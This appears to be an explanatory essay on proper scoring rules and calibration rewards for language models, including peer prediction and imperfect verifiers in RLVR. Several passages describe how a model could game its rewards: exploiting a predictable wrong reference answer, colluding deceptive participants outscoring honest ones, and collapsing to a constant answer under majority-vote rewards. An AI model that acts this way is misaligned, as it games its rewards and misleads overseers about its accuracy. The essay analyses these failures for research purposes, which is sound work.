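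Much of Joyce's argument still works after this change. Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, concludes that a rational person's beliefs should be averages of the possible truth values, weighted by how likely each possibility seems to her. If true and false are the only statuses, these averages are ordinary probabilities. More generally, as long as every status has a load between 0 and 1, beliefs that aren't such averages are accuracy-dominated. According to Williams, if the scoring rule is proper, beliefs that are such averages aren't dominated. This matches the result for soft labels, where the best report is the average outcome.

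Some of the probability axioms carry over too. Williams defines logical consequence so that B follows from A if B's numerical truth value is never lower than A's. On this definition, a rational person is never less confident of B than of A when B follows from A, and gives logical truths a probability of 1 and logical falsehoods 0.

The rule for adding probabilities is less robust because it depends on how "or" and "and" work. *Supervaluationism*, for example, counts a vague claim as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. If Patchy is a borderline case of red, "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" is true and has a value of 1, but each half has a value of 0. Someone who knows this should be certain of the whole and give no credence to either half, so her credence in the whole isn't the sum of her credences in the halves.

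These results require each status to have a number. Williams cites the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who accepts a third status for paradoxical sentences but denies that it gives any guidance about what to believe. Without a number for that status, we can't measure how far a degree of belief is from it, much as Metaculus gives no score on a question it annuls. Other philosophers think borderline cases call for a more complicated state than a single degree of belief, and Williams's argument doesn't cover these views either.

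A related argument is that people with irrational beliefs would accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Williams credits the mathematician Jeff Paris with extending the argument to non-classical truth values. However, *Nonclassical probability, convex hulls, and Dutch books* distinguishes finding the axioms that such weighted averages satisfy from showing that rationality requires following them. The paper suggests that the second task calls for a different definition of a Dutch book.

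Fractional targets can be useful even if every claim is true or false. In his paper on conditionalization, Williams also measures distance from the beliefs that someone with better but still incomplete information ought to have. Suppose tomorrow's barometer reading will justify a belief in rain of either 0.9 or 0.4. Someone whose belief is 0.95 today is farther from both numbers than someone whose belief is 0.9. The targets are fractions because the reading won't settle whether it will rain, even though it either will or won't.

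### Recording two values

In Waghmare and Ziegel's general definition, the outcome can come from any set for which one can define probabilities, such as temperatures, directions on a circle or paths of a moving object. The set {0, 1} is the simplest case. A scoring rule needs one realized value from the set. Whoever designs the record decides whether a claim must be marked true or false or can have a value in between, and whether to leave out the difficult cases.

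A defender of the argument can reply that most factual training data records claims as true or false. Damani and colleagues' exact matcher, for example, either accepts or rejects an answer. Hardly anyone would want a third option for a question such as which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and a designer can remove questions where people would want one. In such training, the signal sorts answers into two classes, apart from any grading mistakes.

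This reply is right about such datasets, but it relies on the designer's decision to record two values. Recording two values also doesn't imply that the claims themselves are all true or false. If seven of ten judges call a borderline swatch red, a designer can enter their ten verdicts separately as ones and zeros, and the model's best report will still be 0.7.

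## Scoring methods that do without the outcome

A designer who can't find out whether claims are true may still be able to record something else, such as an unreliable grader's verdict, a crowd's forecast or another person's answer to the same question. Economists and computer scientists have built scoring methods that use such records and still reward honesty. These methods are the best counterexamples to the argument that a scoring rule needs a resolved truth value, because they score a claim without anyone checking whether it is true.

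### Correcting for a grader's errors

Suppose a grader rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Liu and Chen correct for such errors with a *surrogate scoring rule*, which mixes the two losses that an ordinary proper rule assigns to a report. Let e₁ be the false-negative rate, here 0.3, and e₀ the false-positive rate, here 0.1. The corrected losses are

accepted: [(1 − e₀) S(q, 1) − e₁ S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

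rejected: [(1 − e₁) S(q, 0) − e₀ S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

If the claim is true, the grader accepts it with probability 1 − e₁ and rejects it with probability e₁. Weighting the corrected losses by these probabilities makes the S(q, 0) terms cancel. The S(q, 1) terms have total weight (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₁ − e₀ and cancels the denominator, leaving S(q, 1), the loss for a true claim. The same calculation for a false claim leaves S(q, 0).

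For a report of 0.8, which has ordinary Brier losses of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64)/0.6 = −0.26 after an acceptance and (0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04)/0.6 = 0.74 after a rejection. A true claim is accepted with probability 0.7, so its expected loss is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. A false claim is accepted with probability 0.1, so its expected loss is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. These match the losses under a perfect grader, so the forecaster still minimizes her expected loss by reporting the probability she believes.

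The correction amounts to using a soft label that falls outside the range 0 to 1. The Brier loss becomes a weighted average of the losses for true and false, where the weight on true is 1.5 for an acceptance here and about −0.17 for a rejection. These weights average 1 over true claims and 0 over false ones.

Single scores become noisier, though. If the grader made each kind of error 45% of the time, the same report would score −2.66 after an acceptance and 3.34 after a rejection. The average would still be right, but estimating it for true claims would take about 42 times as many claims as with the better grader. If the two error rates add up to 1, as when the grader accepts 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to more than 1, the formula still works because it in effect reverses the verdicts.

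Computing these scores doesn't require knowing whether any particular claim is true. But it does require the grader's error rates, which measure how often its verdicts disagree with the truth. The most direct way to estimate them is to check a sample of verdicts against correct answers. The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same, and training can change them. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and it can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. With the original grader, the confidence that maximizes its expected score is 0.5. If the model learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts 40% of the time, up from 10%, and the designer keeps using the old rates, the grader accepts 55% of the model's answers and the best confidence becomes (0.55 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.75.

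### Scoring against an estimate

Some questions take too long to settle. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) give the example of whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, and doubt that forecasters would wait that long for payment. Their *proxy scoring rule* replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, so the Brier loss becomes the squared difference between the report and the estimate. This rule is strictly proper exactly when the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the event's probability, for the same reason as with soft labels.

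Individual estimates can be wrong as long as their errors average out. If the estimates are 0.1 too high on average, the report that scores best on average will also be 0.1 too high.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on a geopolitical forecasting tournament with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. Their estimate was the forecasters' average probability, pushed away from 0.5 so that an average of 0.7 became 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84. They estimated that, with 30 questions, proxy scores would identify the better of two forecasters 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy scores did slightly better, presumably because a crowd's forecast varies less than the outcome of a single event.

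This is a respectable result for a method that can be applied before outcomes are known. However, researchers chose the formula's exponent of 2 in earlier seasons of the tournament, based on how well the resulting forecasts matched events. The method therefore relied on the outcomes of past questions, though not of current ones.

### Scoring reports against other people's reports

Some questions, such as whether a restaurant is good, may have no objective answer to wait for. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed *peer prediction* for these questions. A central organiser uses one rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast.

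In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of buyers a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45%. The probability that another buyer has a good experience should therefore be 0.71 for a buyer who had a good one and 0.54 for a buyer who had a bad one. The buyer reports only "good" or "bad", and the organiser, who knows these figures, looks up the matching probability and scores it against the other buyer's report.

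Simply paying raters for agreement would fail here, because even a buyer who had a bad experience thinks the next buyer probably had a good one, so she would say "good". Under the log score, however, she expects a loss of 0.69 if she honestly says "bad" and 0.75 if she says "good", because a false "good" commits her to a forecast of 0.71, which she considers too high.

The scoring rule now uses the other buyer's report as the outcome. The rule scores the claim "the other buyer will say 'good'", which that report makes true or false. The calculation doesn't use the product's actual quality.

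The guarantee is that honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each buyer does best to be honest if the other buyers are. The proof assumes that the buyers' experiences are independent given the product's quality, and that everyone starts with the same probabilities, which the organiser knows. It also assumes that each possible experience implies a different forecast of what others will report.

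But there are other equilibria. If everyone else says "good" regardless of experience, a buyer does best to say "good" too, because she is then scored on the higher forecast. In this example, each buyer then loses −ln 0.71 ≈ 0.34, less than the average loss of 0.63 for honest buyers, even though the reports give the organiser no information.

Later mechanisms removed some of this advantage. Liu and Chen note that in several of them no equilibrium pays more than the honest one, although at least one other pays the same. They also cite an experiment in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. Witkowski and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

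### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004, the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which no longer requires the organiser to know everyone's initial probabilities. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. She earns points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

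*Collective Revelation* gives the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. Suppose that red drinkers expect 60% of people to choose red, while white drinkers expect only 40% to. A red drinker then expects white to get 40% of the answers, and she expects white drinkers to predict too few reds. She therefore expects the geometric average of everyone's predictions, which Prelec's formula uses, to be 0.51 for red and 0.47 for white. Her points are the logarithm of the ratio of her answer's actual share to its average prediction, so she expects 0.16 points for answering "red" and −0.16 for answering "white".

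The method works here because people treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. According to *Collective Revelation*, this result assumes that independent random events determine each person's belief and that everyone knows how those events are distributed. A respondent who considers her taste unusual for reasons the model leaves out may have no incentive to answer honestly. As in peer prediction, the guarantee holds only if the other respondents are honest.

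A wine preference has no truth value beyond what the respondent privately thinks, so nobody could have supplied an outcome. The Bayesian Truth Serum is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that honesty always requires an external check. Researchers tested the method, however, on questions with known answers. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them.

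Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose answers to factual questions. Many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. If 40% of people say no and the average prediction was that 25% would, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, even though most people said yes. MIT News reported that choosing surprisingly popular answers led to 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority voting, on questions that included state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices.

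This procedure can find the right answer when the majority is wrong, but only if some people know the right answer and also know that others don't. If everybody believed that Philadelphia was the capital, nobody would give the "no" answers that the method needs.

### Why Liu and Chen still need one bit

Liu and Chen combine peer reports with their surrogate rule. They treat a randomly chosen peer's report as an unreliable grader's verdict, then estimate its error rates from how often peers agree. Each claim goes to three people. If their errors are independent, three frequencies are enough to work out the error rates: how often one peer says "true", how often two both do, and how often all three do.

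Suppose 60% of claims are true and peers say "true" for 70% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. One peer says "true" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. Two peers both say it with probability 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.298, and three peers with probability 0.206.

Now suppose that only 40% of claims are true, and that peers say "true" for 10% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. These peers are wrong most of the time, perhaps because they have agreed to reverse their answers. All three frequencies are the same as before, and Liu and Chen prove that comparing larger groups of peers would add no information. The data therefore have the same symmetry between the labels 1 and 0 as the formula.

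Liu and Chen assume the designer knows one bit of information, which is whether more than half of the claims are true. If so, the peers in the example are mostly right; otherwise they are mostly wrong, and the surrogate rule reverses their reports. The bit is useless if exactly half the claims are true, so Liu and Chen exclude that case. A designer could instead assume that peers are right more often than wrong, but that would also be an assumption about the truth.

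The method needs only one bit for a whole set of claims, rather than a truth value for each, and it gives a stronger guarantee than Miller and colleagues' equilibrium. With enough people and claims, honesty is a person's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that she treats all her claims the same way and the others' reports carry some information. If everyone else always says "true", the estimated error rates add up to 1 and she scores zero whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by joining them.

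Liu and Chen compared the estimated error rates with the actual ones on seven sets of human judgments. For one set of questions about US state capitals, people missed 53% of true claims and accepted 23% of false ones, and the estimates were 51% and 19%. For skin lesions, the actual rates were 29% and 43%, but the estimates were 13% and 29%. These estimates were plausibly too low because some lesions mislead most people in the same way. People who make the same mistakes agree more often than independent judges would, and the method counts agreement as evidence of accuracy.

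### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, then estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the difference

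ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer),

where the source is the participant who receives the reward and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The procedure goes through every pairing of source and target and adds up the rewards.

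Each logarithm is a log score with its sign reversed, and the outcome is the text that the target wrote, so the method needs no reference answer. Qiu and colleagues argue that an honest, informative answer should help an expert predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions across 85 domains and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers first damaged an 8B model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to imitate the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score.

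The second stage recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than asking a language model to judge the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Since the reward never used an answer key, this is evidence that tying a model's reward to other models' answers can move it towards the truth. However, three of the four participants weren't trying to deceive, so the expert mostly had to predict honest attempts.

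In the theory behind the method, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Participants are honest if they report the answers they privately hold, even if those answers are mistaken. The theorem allows other equilibria to give the same reward. With an accurate expert, the average reward measures how much information one answer carries about another, and this amount doesn't change if all participants consistently reverse their answers.

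Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not collusion. In their tests on groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored worse than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, though mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

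Throughout the paper, small experts work better. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on the testimony more than a capable one, who can work out the answer alone, so misleading testimony damages the weak juror's prediction more and penalizes the witness more. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. The juror comparison explains why a larger expert might be less useful, but it doesn't obviously explain a negative correlation.

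Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes/no label tend to be low. Averages by subject looked better in mathematics and biology, where the correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.80 and 0.82, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For choosing an expert, they sensibly recommend testing candidates on a small set of questions whose true answers someone already knows.

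### Majority votes and the model's own certainty

A simpler reward without labels uses only one model. The model answers a question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as the reference. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Majority voting makes a model's most common answer look more reliable. If a model gets a yes/no question right in 70% of independent attempts, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. If it gets the question right in only 40% of attempts, the majority is right 32% of the time, and training usually rewards the wrong answer. Adding a calibration reward wouldn't help, because the model would score best by reporting the probability that its answer matches the majority.

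The model also produces the reference, so training can change both sides of the comparison. A model that answered "7" to every question would always match its own majority and earn the full reward. This is the same kind of uninformative equilibrium as buyers who always say "good", except that one model can reach it alone. Qiu and colleagues' reward offers some protection, since an answer that never varies doesn't help an accurate expert predict anything.

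Their paper also reports that majority voting depends on a truthful majority and can't evaluate long written arguments, since no two match word for word. They tested a consistency-based method on answers from four models with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. Its scores correlated with correctness at between −0.02 and 0.15, depending on the size of the judge. The correlation was 0.24 when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly.

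*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewards a model for its own certainty and doesn't use the outcome at all, so the model has no reason to report doubt.

### What connects the record to the truth

The methods that reward honest reports all replace the outcome with an observed value. They fail in different ways because that value relates to the truth differently in each method.

| Method | Value in place of the outcome | When it misleads |
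|---|---|---|
| Surrogate scoring rule | An unreliable grader's verdict | The grader's error rates differ from the assumed ones |
| Proxy scoring rule | An estimated probability | The estimate is too high or too low on average |
| Miller and colleagues' peer prediction | Another rater's report | Other raters coordinate on an uninformative answer |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | The share of people who give each answer | People's own opinions don't inform their predictions in the assumed way |
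| Liu and Chen's truth serum | A peer's report | Peers make the same mistakes, or the one bit is wrong |
| Qiu and colleagues' method | Another model's answer | Enough participants deceive together |

These methods refute the argument in its literal form, because a scoring rule can reward an honest probability for a claim without anyone ever establishing whether the claim is true. The designer still needs some observable value and a reason to think that it varies with the truth of the claim. For opinions and tastes, the relevant truth is what the respondent privately thinks.

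A designer may reply that this is enough in practice. Weather records and answer keys also contain mistakes, and people still use them for scoring. An unreliable grader with well-measured error rates can be more useful than an unchecked reference file. In Qiu and colleagues' training experiment, the model became more accurate even though the reward used no answer key, which supports the designer's view. A designer who can occasionally check a sample of claims can also find out whether the assumed link still holds.

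The reply is weakest when the peers share an error, since their reports can't reveal it. Suppose all of Liu and Chen's peers learned a subject from the same textbook, which has some mistakes, and repeat its answers. If 60% of the claims are true according to the book, each peer says "true" for 60% of them, and any two or three peers all say "true" for the same 60%. Given that most claims are true, this perfect agreement fits only an error rate of zero on true claims and zero on false ones. The surrogate rule then becomes an ordinary Brier score computed against the textbook's answers. A forecaster who is 90% sure of a claim that is false according to the book loses 0.81 by reporting 0.9 and nothing by reporting 0.

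Language models are at risk of agreeing on a wrong answer because developers train many of them on much the same text. Adding more models trained on that text makes the agreement look stronger without making the answers more accurate. An answer key would catch the mistake unless its author had relied on the same source.

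## What stands in for truth when a language model is trained

Engineers can change a calibration reward in two independent ways. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write the reward as

isCorrect × f(q) + (1 − isCorrect) × g(q),

where q is the model's stated confidence, f(q) is the reward for a correct answer and g(q) is the reward for an incorrect one. The remaining term, isCorrect, is an *evaluator* that returns 1 or 0. In Damani and colleagues' reward, f(q) is 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) is −q². The correctness-only reward sets f to 1 and g to 0 at every confidence.

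Only the evaluator judges whether an answer is true, and the formula takes that verdict as an input. When the exact matcher rejects "St. Louis" over its spelling, the model receives g(q), just as it would for "Chicago". A designer could change either the evaluator or the formula without changing the other, for example by replacing the matcher with a panel of historians or the Brier score with the log score.

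Tan and colleagues prove which pairs of f and g reward both honest confidence and correct answers. Their proofs assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that isCorrect identifies that set. This is reasonable for a paper about formulas, but it means that a designer can't use the proofs to judge whether a particular evaluator is any good.

### Where the outcomes come from

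A language model's training begins with a scoring rule. During *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the log score for the token that came next in the text. That token is known almost without error, but it resolves a claim about the text rather than about the world. If 30% of the documents that a model can't tell apart continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the probability that scores best for "Sydney" is 0.3, even though the capital is Canberra. A model that can tell careful authors from careless ones will score better by giving "Sydney" a lower probability after the careful ones. Knowing the truth therefore helps the model only by helping it predict what people wrote.

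In later training, the outcome often comes from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. Exact string matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers that are written differently from the reference, such as "St. Louis" when the reference is "Saint Louis".

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues use Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equivalent, so 0.5 can match 1/2. Simpler checkers miss such matches. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was 448/15625, the same number. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an answer that passes a rule-based mathematics checker is almost certainly right, but these checkers accepted only 78% of the right answers on one difficult dataset and fewer than 60%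 on general science questions. They also rejected more right answers from more capable models.

One way to measure such errors is to compare the checker with a better judge, but that judge may also be wrong. *General-Reasoner* (2025), for example, reports that a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers across many subjects that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash model had judged correct. Some of the rejected answers may have been wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids this problem by rewriting the reference answer without changing its meaning. Any checker that rejects the rewritten answer has therefore made a mistake, and no second judge is needed. Most of the mistakes it found came from how checkers standardise an answer's format before comparing it, and were easy to fix.

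A checker's results depend on its settings as well as its program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

No checker can make up for a wrong reference. The survey reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

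For code, the grader usually runs the model's program on some test inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that such tests check necessary conditions for correctness. A program that fails is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on an untested input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

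The claim about failing programs holds only if the tests are correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. Another study compared the original tests for a set of Python problems with stricter tests. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the stricter ones rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

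Even when the program Lean can check each step of a mathematical proof, somebody still has to translate the original problem correctly into a formal statement. Lean verifies only that the proof establishes that statement.

Designers often use another language model as a judge when no program can compare the answers. One method that Tan and colleagues cite attaches a confidence to each sentence of a long answer, then uses the log score to rate that confidence against a judgement of whether the sentence is factually correct. Language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The judge accepted one response that had miscopied the problem and then printed a long row of empty answer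 boxes.

This tendency isn't universal. Gupta and Joshi cite one model-based grader that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A panel of judges also adds less when its members make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

The outcome of a forecasting question doesn't exist when the model replies, so any mistake in the recorded answer enters later, when somebody reads the news or an official statistic and records what happened. That person can misread the source, and the source can be wrong. Suppose a question asks whether the economy shrank last quarter, and the resolver answers yes because the first official estimate shows that it did. If statisticians later revise the figure to show that it didn't, the resolver's answer is wrong about the economy, even though it matches the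 first estimate. A forecaster who foresees such a revision would still score best by predicting the first estimate.

### The best report under an imperfect grader

Let α be the grader's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate. A right answer is accepted with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α, so an answer with probability p of being right has an acceptance probability of

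(1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p.

Cai and colleagues state the same relation for a single answer, replacing p with the answer's truth value, 1 or 0. Under a strictly proper rule, the model's best report is the average outcome, which here is this acceptance probability. If p is 0.9, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, the best report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

| Probability that the answer is right | Best report with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 |
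|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

A model trained this way would learn to assign a probability of 0.8 to answers that are certainly right. A calibration test with the same grader would show no error, even though the model would be underconfident about answers that are probably right and overconfident about those that are probably wrong.

If α and β are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, the model's reports still rank answers correctly, and anyone who knows the two rates can recover p. Neither holds if the rates vary from answer to answer. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues set α to 0.2 for all answers, but β to 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for others, such as decimals. With these rates, the best report for a decimal answer that is 90% likely to be right is 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.515. The best report for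 a standard-format answer that is only 60% likely to be right is higher, at 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65, so a user who chose the answer with the higher report would choose the one more likely to be wrong.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose the reference file lists Chicago as the host of the 1904 Olympics. This is a plausible mistake, since the organisers awarded those Games to Chicago before moving them to St. Louis. The matcher will always accept "Chicago" and reject "St. Louis". If the model can predict this, it gets the best score by reporting a confidence of 1 in the false answer and 0 in the true one.

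| Answer | Stated confidence | Damani and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1 | 1 |
| Chicago | 0 | 0 |
| St. Louis | 0 | 0 |
| St. Louis | 1 | −1 |

The best response is therefore "Chicago" with full confidence. The historically correct answer, stated confidently, earns the lowest reward in the table.

To exploit the mistake, the model has to predict it. It might be able to if it sees the same question repeatedly during training, or if the mistakes follow a pattern, as they might if the references all came from one outdated almanac or from another language model with similar misconceptions. If the model can't predict the mistake, it will probably answer "St. Louis" and lose some reward, but it won't learn a general lesson from one bad reference among thousands of good ones.

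When a grader rejects an answer, the loss depends only on the model's confidence, so the reward can't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one rejected by mistake. Suppose the correct answer is "St. Louis" and the model's confidence is 0.8. The model gets the same Brier loss for answering "Chicago" when the reference is correct as for answering "St. Louis" when the reference is wrong.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result about accepted answers. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against an automatic checker.) They assume that the checker never rejects a right answer, then compare a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the training record, including the responses, rewards, gradients and model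 weights, has the same probability distribution.

An alarm that uses only this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not the checker has accepted any wrong answers. No program can guarantee the correct label for a particular accepted answer from this record, even if it is told that some accepted answers are wrong. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't help. Moya and colleagues propose *audits*, in which someone establishes whether a sample of the accepted answers is actually correct.

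Their assumption excludes wrongly rejected answers, but the same reasoning applies to them. Changing which rejected answers are actually right would also leave the record unchanged.

The result limits what can be guaranteed. The proof holds the starting model fixed and varies which answers are correct, as if the two were unrelated. But pretraining on a large amount of text may have given the model information about which city hosted the Games, so its weights could offer a clue that the reference is wrong. We would still need evidence from outside the training record to know that the model was right and the reference was wrong.

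### Random errors and predictable ones

An imperfect grader can still stand in for truth if its errors are rare and unpredictable, because a model then can't predict the verdict better than by predicting the truth. With α and β both at 0.02, the best report for an answer that is 90% likely to be right is 0.884, which is close enough to 0.9 for most purposes. To predict whether a checker will accept 391 as the product of 17 and 23, the model has to work out the product or remember it, since knowing that the checker makes occasional random mistakes doesn't help it tell whether 391 is correct.

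The reply holds even if errors are common. Following an earlier study, Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. If an answer has probability p of being right, it is accepted with probability α + (1 − α − β)p, where the false-positive rate α and the false-negative rate β are the same for every answer. A feature of an answer therefore helps to predict the verdict only if it helps to predict whether the answer is right. An error is *systematic* if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that property.

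Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how much random error training can tolerate. Their answer depends on

J = 1 − α − β,

which is a right answer's chance of acceptance minus a wrong answer's chance. J also multiplies p in the formula for the best report, so at J = 0 the best report is α for every answer.

The analysis covers a common training algorithm known as GRPO. It gives the model's responses to one question a reward each, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If w is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, then in the simplest version of the analysis w changes at the rate

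−η(J/σ)w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative in this expression, so its sign decides the direction. Wrong answers should die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, while at J = 0 there should be no systematic change. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow training down without changing its destination, as long as J is positive. They expect a J of 0.5 to require roughly twice as many steps as a perfect grader.

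They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, which they trained to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. Unit tests judged whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped these verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run. The reward depended only on correctness and the model stated no confidence, so the experiment shows whether right answers became more common, not whether confidence followed the formula for the best report. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

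| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The change appears at J = 0, as the theory predicts. A grader slightly worse than chance nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while a grader that rejected 70% of right answers still improved it. The evidence that grading errors affect only the speed of learning is weaker, because the runs with noisy graders hadn't caught up when training ended. Rad and colleagues take no position on whether they eventually would.

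In the two runs with J = 0.3, wrong acceptances also did more harm than wrong rejections. The formula suggests why. If the model solved 12.8% of the attempts in every group, the rewards would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 with the false-positive grader and 0.19 with the false-negative one. Because the formula divides by this standard deviation, learning would start more than twice as fast with the false-negative grader.

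Cai and colleagues' judge looks worse when measured by J than by the raw counts on their 500 problems. The errors are counted out of all 500 answers, so calculating α and β also requires the number of right answers. If 260 were right, the rule-based checker would have α = 0, β = 52/260 = 0.2 and J = 0.8. The judge would have α = 168/240 = 0.7, β = 81/260 ≈ 0.31 and J ≈ −0.01. The judge's J would not exceed 0.04 for any number of right answers, so its verdicts on these problems carried almost no information about correctness.

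Cai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with rule-based rewards, but only to 29.6% with rewards from a judge. The judge's J may have been higher on the training problems than on those 500 problems, since a J near zero should have produced almost no improvement.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they judge correctness by a finite set of tests, so a J of 1 in their experiment means perfect agreement with those tests. A program that passes because the tests omit a difficult case counts as correct in both training and validation.

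Their random flips also differ from the errors of real test suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that if weak tests accept a wrong program once, they accept it every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that such predictable errors can make training stall or collapse, and do less damage when they occur less consistently. An average error rate does not distinguish random errors from consistent ones. A false-positive rate of 0.1 could mean that every wrong answer has a 10% chance of acceptance, or that one wrong answer in ten always passes. With the same β, J is identical in both cases. But in the second case, a model that learns to recognise the wrong answers that pass scores best by stating a confidence of 1 in each of them.

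## Training experiments with scoring-rule rewards

A model trained on a scoring-rule reward may not learn to state the confidence that maximizes its expected reward. Several groups have trained models this way and measured the confidence the models state.

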